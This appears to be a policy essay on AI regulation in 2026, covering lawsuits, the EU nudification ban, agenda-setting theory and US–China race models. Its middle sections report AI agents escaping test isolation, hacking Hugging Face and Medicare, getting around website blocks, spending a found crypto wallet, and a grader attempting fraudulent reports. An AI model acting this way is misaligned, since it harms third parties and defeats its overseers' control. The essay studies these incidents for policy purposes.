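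The third argument is about whether governments should aim for non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous models in few hands through licensing or limits on open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach brittle in their 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Nuclear non-proliferation works as well as it does because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but competitors match the best models within months, and people can use a finished open model without training it further. A government that kept pursuing non-proliferation would have to keep adding restrictions, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could make them all ineffective.

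They prefer resilience, which means making society harder to hurt, no matter which AI model an attacker uses. Governments would help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix software flaws, pay outsiders who report them, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out stronger measures, but they want more justification for any that restrict people before harm is evident, burden someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypass the normal process of government. The directive against Fable 5 arguably did all three.

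Resilience has its own difficulties. The two authors acknowledge that attackers don't wait for slow adoption, and that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which American government does badly. Resilience also works better against misuse than against loss of control, since defenders need some idea of what they are defending against. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the two authors give some risks low priority after labeling them "speculative". This objection seems fair, because a risk that is hard to estimate isn't necessarily small.

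### How the authors answered the events of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. The incident challenged Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier claim that risks come mainly from deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

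They argued that known control methods would have prevented the attack. They also thought the incidents supported their expectation of gradual change, because the misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm.

The point about known methods is persuasive, though it's not much comfort if companies don't use them. The point about gradual change has a selection problem. Investigators find the agents that hide badly, so we would expect a record full of clumsy agents whether or not there were also careful ones.

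Their proposals have moved closer to those of people who worry about catastrophe. They want laws that make companies liable for what their agents do, more research on control, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They still see hacking as a specific risk that needs its own defences, and don't think rogue agents are inherently catastrophic.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

A reviewer for Jotwell pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not apply to laws about harms such as deepfakes. Two recent government actions, one American and one European, responded to such harms.

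On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. All the attorneys general who sued in October except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so many officials in Trump's party evidently don't share Vance's priorities.

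The central allegation is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't, particularly for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse the company of making its models flatter users to keep them engaged, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. No court has ruled on the claims.

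*Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws. The states therefore didn't have to wait for Congress or define a frontier model. A similar strategy won $942 million from Meta. But a deception claim depends on what a company said, so a developer could reduce its legal exposure by promising less about safety, without making its product safer.

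The attorneys general went beyond present harms. They also cited the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Their examples of false reassurance include a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, which they say OpenAI did not keep. The same evidence can apparently support complaints about both a teenager's chatbot and escaping agents.

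### The EU's nudification ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Under the deal that lawmakers reached in May, the ban also applies to systems marketed without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The developer of a general image generator is therefore not exempt just because it built the tool for another purpose.

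Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a developer that neglects catastrophic risks. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the two maximums would be €1.4 billion and €600 million.

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents national governments, introduced it in March, and the European Parliament added its own version. Children's groups had campaigned for it since February. But the digital-rights group EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the ban through the wrong process, still let companies export prohibited systems, and weakened the AI Act overall.

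The EU's ban on AI nudification targets a clear harm and carries a heavy fine, but it did not produce quick results. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports a study for Green members of the European Parliament, which found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online on the ban's first day, though one day is too short a test. The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the apps from spreading. If the Commission can't reach a site's operator, it may have to rely on these companies to keep users from reaching the site.

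### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious each outcome was.

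Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Study (2024) | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms after existential headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 3,000 Americans | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
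| May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Seriousness down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36, on 10-point scales |
| June | 4,800 Americans | Capability up 0.12 on a 5-point scale; seriousness up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on 10-point scales |

Only the February result was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it went in the opposite direction from distraction. The drop in seriousness in May was very close to significant. But the June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a real drop as large as May's looks unlikely. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

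These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public care less about bias or job losses. They don't show what years of such headlines would do, and they can't show what happens in a legislature. A survey participant can worry about one more thing without worrying less about the rest, but a committee that spends a month on loss of control has a month less for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

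Legislators' behaviour gives mixed evidence that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The EU delayed its rules on AI in hiring but kept the timetable for its rules on catastrophic risks, which fits the claim, although unfinished technical standards probably explain the delay better. In the US Senate, by contrast, Ted Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, a present concern.

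### Measures that serve both, and cases where they compete

Some people who worry about catastrophe reply that governments needn't choose, because the same measures often help with both kinds of harm. Outside testers could check whether a model helps with a biological weapon and how it responds to a suicidal teenager. Incident reports could reveal both dangerous medical advice and an AI agent's escape. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for independent safety researchers among the measures that both sides already support.

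Incident reporting and audits address present harms only if legislators write the rules broadly enough. One user's suicide after talking to a chatbot would almost certainly not count as a reportable incident under California's SB 53. An auditor hired to assess catastrophic risk has no reason to look for a flaw like the one in Epic's sepsis tool.

The two agendas also conflict in places. To catch someone planning an attack, a company has to monitor conversations, and more monitoring means less privacy for everyone else. Limits on open weights might keep hacking tools from criminals for a few months, but they would leave independent researchers more dependent on the companies they study. The EU's thinly staffed AI Office has to help enforce the nudification ban while supervising frontier developers.

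Conflicts are sharpest when legislators bargain. Consumer groups opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which gave up state AI laws in exchange for federal safety duties. Someone who cared only about catastrophe might reasonably have accepted that deal.

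## Do governments act on warnings, or only after incidents?

A familiar view is that legislators pass safety laws only after a disaster. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe. If governments treat AI the same way, they will make rules on loss of control only after the first serious case, when the rules might be useless.

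### Kingdon and Birkland

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three things happen more or less separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem; specialists work on solutions, often years before anyone wants them; and politics changes through elections, new appointments or shifts in public mood. A new policy becomes likely when a problem, a ready solution and a political opening coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. A crisis can make officials notice a problem, but so can a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme.

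In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a classic case. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill. Hurricanes led to much less change, partly because no organised group was ready to use them to press for reform.

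In Kingdon's theory, a government can act on a harm before it happens if tests show the danger growing, someone has a workable rule, and a politician has a reason to back it. Birkland's theory implies that such a harm will get little attention until something sudden happens. Even a near miss can be enough, because it can convince people that something worse is possible, and this makes the two theories harder to tell apart. The clearest evidence for Birkland's theory would be a jump in activity right after an event, with little before it.

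### When waiting makes sense

Officials have a legitimate reason to wait, since an early rule may turn out to be useless. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and about which safeguards work comes in slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma."

The strength of the case for waiting depends a lot on whether legislators can undo a mistake. Suppose a rule would cost companies $100 million a year, there is an even chance that it is useless, and a year's experience would reveal which. If legislators would promptly repeal a useless rule, acting now instead of next year costs $100 million. It is worthwhile if the rule would prevent more than that in expected damage during the first year. If a useless rule would stay in force for ten years, acting now costs:

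$100 million + 50% × 9 × $100 million = $550 million

The rule would have to prevent more than five times as much damage in its first year, although the danger is the same.

The example assumes that officials learn while they wait. In 2026 they learned a lot about AI agents, but often only when companies chose to tell them.

### The agent incidents

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. In tests that Anthropic had meant to run in isolation, one Claude model had got into a production database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic's models gained unauthorized 'real-world' access during testing* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that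 Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 tests by the time it announced the results on 30 July.

OpenAI set up a public page for such cases, which listed 19 by mid-October. The earliest dates from January, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). One agent, blocked from a government website, got around the controls and took 24 years of hospital-bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task. Both had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

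Yoshua Bengio suspects that training encouraged this behaviour. If an automated grader fails to detect that a model cheated, it rewards the model, which becomes more likely to cheat again. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

### The Medicare breach

The incident with the largest political effect so far began early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

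Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed that day.
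- On 11 September, staff found the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- Around 19 September, nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described an OpenAI agent's breach of Medicare in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said officials did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). OpenAI's agents had also breached at least three other Australian government websites.

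News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia. The government then took nine days to pass the news on to the prime minister's office.

Australia already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that AI companies may face a similar duty for breaches their products carry out. If such a duty had applied from OpenAI's discovery, Services Australia would have learned of the breach by mid-August, almost four weeks sooner. But the duty would not have shortened the 54 days before that discovery. A law would have to require developers to monitor their agents to do that. OpenAI says it now monitors all training and evaluation traffic for misalignment.

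The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faults the government. Existing procedures suited attacks by malicious hackers, but not by an AI agent that nobody had told to attack, and officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they were unsure how novel it was. "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now," the review says.

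### How much did the breach change Australian policy?

In late 2025 Australia's position was close to Britain's. *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (Crivellaro) reported that the government's National AI Plan set up no standalone AI laws. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, made existing law the foundation, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise. By March 2026 the government had also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

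Australian officials responded to Anthropic's Mythos that spring with advice and existing powers. The Home Affairs department told agencies to fix basic security and said agencies did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The financial regulator threatened to act against banks and insurers that failed to control AI risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026).

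On 15 July Albanese promised to set up an AI office in his own department and end the government's case-by-case approach, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). The opposition said this would just create more bureaucracy. Services Australia did not open OpenAI's email until eight weeks after Albanese's announcement.

On 10 November, ministers announced a tougher plan to create an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to assess risks, secure their models both during development and after release, and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. The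 legislation is due in 2027.

The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though some commit it to very little. One is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, so the ministers' announcement went further than the advice. Another is for agencies to consider changing the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a suggested "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. This would fill a gap, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind and OpenAI says the breach was not intentional. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

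Australia has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because both have local partners for very large data centres that still need government approval. The breach may lead planning authorities to ask more of them. The review also recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to increase that leverage. But a government that wants the investment may hesitate to punish the companies.

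ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the breach. The breach probably did prompt the regulator and the penalties, but The Straits Times reports that the government was already calling for tighter regulation and preparing AI laws for 2027. In Kingdon's terms, Albanese's July promise provided much of the political opening, foreign laws offered ready solutions, and the breach made the problem vivid. Birkland's theory fits the sudden increase in ambition after September, but it fits less well with how the news came out, since officials knew about the breach nearly two weeks before the public did. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

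### What came before each measure

Australia is one country, and other governments acted before any AI agent had breached their systems.

| Measure | What preceded it | Hazard | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's generative AI measures, August 2023 | The spread of public chatbots | Mostly illegal or harmful content | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Warnings from researchers and company heads | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Yes, until January 2025 |
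| Britain's AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | The same warnings | Weapons, hacking, autonomous models | No |
| EU AI Act's rules on models, August 2024 | ChatGPT's arrival while the law was under negotiation | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, December 2024 | The EU's law | Risks from the largest models, high-impact uses | Yes, with small fines |
| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Sexual deepfakes of real people | Sexual images without consent | Yes |
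| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A vetoed bill and an expert report | Catastrophic risk | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | California's law | Catastrophic risk | Yes, from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Mythos's hacking ability | Advanced hacking | No |
| US directive on Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers getting past its safeguards | Hacking | Yes, for 18 days |
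| EU nudification ban, July 2026 | Sexual deepfakes of real people | Sexual images without consent, child abuse material | Yes, from December 2026 |
| Australia's planned regulator, November 2026 | The Medicare breach | Unsafe frontier models, including rogue agents | Not yet |

Three of the twelve followed harm to real victims, counting the minor harm of the Medicare breach. Two followed evidence of what a model could do. The other seven came after warnings, the spread of chatbots or another government's law, so governments sometimes act without waiting for harm. The EU's model rules and SB 53 are the clearest examples, because they bind companies and cover catastrophes that have never happened.

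Kingdon's theory explains both the EU and California cases fairly well. The AI Act was already before EU lawmakers when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add duties for general-purpose models without starting a new law. In California, a nearly finished bill remained after the veto of SB 1047, and the governor had said the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that governments are tougher after harm. The EU's maximum fine is higher for a nudification app than for neglecting catastrophic risks. The Take It Down Act created a crime and Australia is considering one, while SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation. The EU's power to have a dangerous model recalled is an exception. So is the Fable 5 directive, which took a product off the market because of what attackers might do with it.

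Mythos fits neither answer neatly. It demonstrated a capability and was not a disaster, yet within two months of its announcement an administration opposed to broad safety rules was asking for models before release. People had warned for years that AI would become good at hacking, but this time there were specific flaws in widely used software that outsiders could check. Whether officials can verify a warning may therefore matter more than whether anyone has been hurt. That is discouraging for warnings about loss of control, because nobody can safely demonstrate the full danger and partial demonstrations leave plenty of room for disagreement.

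The table is biased because it leaves out warnings that governments did not act on. The six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 never happened, and Britain's promised bill has not appeared. Incidents do not always lead to action either. Congress has not passed a law in response to the attack on Hugging Face, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed it. The count also depends on which measures are included. American states have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes, and if the table included them, harm would come first in far more cases.

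A bill's introduction date can also give the wrong idea of what prompted it. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's July disclosure, but they had been working on it since before June.

### Counting what legislators talk about

Legislative records can show some of the attention that never becomes law. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up about 21% from 1,557 in 2023. Attention grew in a year without an AI disaster, which fits Kingdon's account better than Birkland's. But the count covers every kind of AI policy and gives a speech about chatbots in schools the same weight as one about human extinction.

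To test the theories properly, researchers would have to sort each mention by hazard and compare the weeks before and after specific events. Birkland did something similar with testimony to Congress. For AI, the obvious dates are 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If talk of loss of control rose steadily through both dates, warnings and test results would be the more likely cause. A sharp rise after 21 July would support Birkland's theory, although legislators can talk about a danger for years without voting on it.

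### Evidence that would settle the question

One test of a measure is whether it outlasts the news that prompted it. Biden's order lasted fifteen months, but it ended because a new president opposed it, not because interest in the warnings had faded. Most other measures are too young to judge. Australia's plan will be a better test, because ministers announced it while the breach was still news and parliament will consider it in 2027. If the penalties and reporting deadlines survive drafting and lobbying, and the regulator gets enough staff to enforce them, the breach will have had a lasting effect.

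Government papers could show how large that effect was. Officials were preparing AI laws before they knew about the Medicare portal breach, so researchers could compare any drafts from July or August with the bill that ministers introduce. If the drafts already provided for a regulator and mandatory reporting, the breach mattered much less than the announcement suggested.

The best evidence might come from OpenAI's list of the organisations it has warned. OpenAI's agents broke into websites while looking for data or trying to finish a task, so which sites they breached probably had little to do with how each country's politicians felt about AI. If OpenAI published the list, researchers could compare governments whose systems the agents breached with similar governments whose systems they did not. There may be too few governments for firm conclusions, but this would be closer to an experiment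 than any comparison of dates.

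## Would restraint by one country hand the lead to another, and could agreement prevent it?

A government that believes a warning about AI may still not act on it if it expects a rival to carry on. President Trump has resisted calls to slow development, arguing that this would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in October, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). If they are right, a country that restrains its own developers gives up its lead and gains little safety, since someone else builds the dangerous system anyway.

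### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain AI development or race. These payoffs are invented:

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US restrains | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the US and China, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the US scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China's leaders can reason in the same way, so both countries race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

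A country racing alone might lose control of the AI it builds. If that danger lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, the US now does better by restraining when China restrains (3 against 2), but still does better by racing when China races (1 against 0). Each country's best choice is to match the other, so the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which the problem is trust.

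How much trust restraint requires depends on how dangerous the technology seems. If the US thinks China will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to the US and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 2, p would have to be above two thirds. If it were worth 3 or more, no amount of trust would be enough.

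In a gloomier version, a race between two countries would probably end in catastrophe for both, so their payoff might be −1 each, which is worse than falling behind. If the lone racer's payoff is still 2, restraint is the best choice whatever the other country does.

Much of the political argument is about which of these games countries are playing. When Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he was describing the prisoner's dilemma. Demis Hassabis, who would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, seems to have the stag hunt in mind. Senator Sanders's bill would pause American development without waiting for anyone else, which makes most sense in the gloomy version. People who agree on the facts about China can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the game.

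### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to finish the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

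A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

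s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The percentages describe an imaginary race and don't estimate the odds in the real one. But they show how much the risk depends on a political judgement about how bad a rival's victory would be. In the first row, leaders who think it would be as bad as a catastrophe accept a 50% chance of catastrophe, while leaders who think it would be half as bad take full precautions. With five teams instead of two, the 50% would rise to 80%.

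Information about teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Inspectors build trust when they confirm that a country is keeping to a limit, but they might speed up the race if they also report how good its models are.

The model also gives some support to the American position. When both teams know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a bigger lead leaves more room for caution. Bessent made a similar argument about diplomacy in May, when he said the US could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to take precautions, and the administration has mostly argued for making it longer.

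### How big is the American lead?

The United States has a very large lead over China in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A companion analysis in November 2026 put that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

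Chip production is more lopsided still. The main limit on Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computation out of each gigabyte. By 2028 it expects the figures to be 11 and 9. Multiplying them gives the gap in total output:

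- 2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220 times
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

So Huawei would roughly halve the gap in two years and still be far behind.

The lead in models is much smaller. Epoch AI also estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this is also a fair guide to how far open models trail. Bessent calls Chinese models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026), though there is no agreed way to measure this. The gap can also close quickly in a particular skill. For example, Moonshot's models became much better at hacking in about three months.

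How can a country with so few chips be only months behind? One reason is that Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei alone. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects them to keep training on Western chips where they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is full of bugs and poorly documented. They can also rent chips abroad. And training one frontier model takes a modest share of a large country's computing power. If the Horinger site ran at 40% of its theoretical maximum, it could perform 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold, in:

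10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 × 10^6 seconds, or about 36 days

A shortage of chips doesn't prevent China from training a frontier model, but it limits how many it can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers its companies can serve.

### Chip export controls

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Presidents of both parties have treated the controls as a way to keep the lead without slowing American companies. In the terms of the game, the controls reduce what China can gain by racing.

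Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* objects that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would provide as much computing power as about 37 sites like Horinger.

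That has not happened. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened access again, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

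Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision about chip sales to China away from the president. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators dropped the Act from the final law, though the law did restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

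The controls probably do slow China down, but they also give Chinese leaders more reason to see the US as an enemy and to build an industry that no American official can cut off. That makes trust harder to establish if the two countries are in a stag hunt, though if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, there was little trust to lose.

### Do safety rules slow developers down?

Nobody has good measurements of whether restraint by one country hands the lead to another. The two cases with known dates are both American. Fable 5 was shut down for about two and a half weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. Both delays cost the companies sales, but neither is known to have stopped their researchers from working on the next model.

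So it matters a great deal what kind of delay a rule causes. Suppose the US starts seven months ahead:

- A 30-day review before every release makes each American model arrive a month later. The public lead falls to six months and stays there.
- A rule that slows American progress by 10% uses up the lead in 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, or nearly six years.
- A complete pause uses it up in seven months.

This assumes steady progress in both countries and no effect of American restraint on China, and either assumption could be wrong. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a short delay at the wrong moment might shrink the American lead far more than this suggests. But American restraint could also slow China, because some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Trump officials complain loudly about this, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework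 means for China*. How much restraint would slow China depends on how far these officials are right.

China already requires government permission before a chatbot opens to the public, and its developers have stayed within months of the frontier. This counts against the view that any release rule makes a country lose the race. But the tests for permission are mostly about content, so they don't show how much a demanding safety review would slow developers down.

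A better objection is that the framework for reviewing American models leaves out open ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied in effect that the framework was never meant for those companies, because it is a system for cooperating with developers before release, and that limits on using Chinese models are a separate issue. That is true, but an American company with a closed model still has to wait while a Chinese competitor doesn't.

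### From Bletchley to Delhi

A country that fears losing its lead could try to get others to accept the same limits. Four global summits have brought the main governments together, but none has produced binding limits.

| Summit | What governments agreed | Who did not sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; countries would support a shared scientific report | All 28 countries present signed, including the US and China, as did the EU |
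| Seoul, May 2024 | To work on thresholds for severe risks and link national AI safety institutes | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable | The US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on wider access to AI, economic growth and trustworthy systems | The US, Britain and China all signed |

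The summits' names partly reflect their change in focus. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Catastrophic risk was the main subject at Bletchley. In Seoul it shared the agenda with innovation and inclusion, although companies also made safety commitments there. By Paris, investment and access had become the main subjects. Poorer countries had good reason to want this change, since most had no frontier developers to restrain and worried about missing the benefits of AI.

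The Seoul summit came closest to a limit, because thresholds could have defined when a model was too dangerous to release. Governments have agreed more easily when an agreement required less of them. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the text included too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice. The US signed in New Delhi, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

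### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 scientists write a yearly report on what AI can do and what risks it brings, without recommending policies. Governments discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue, which is scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military uses. The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against.

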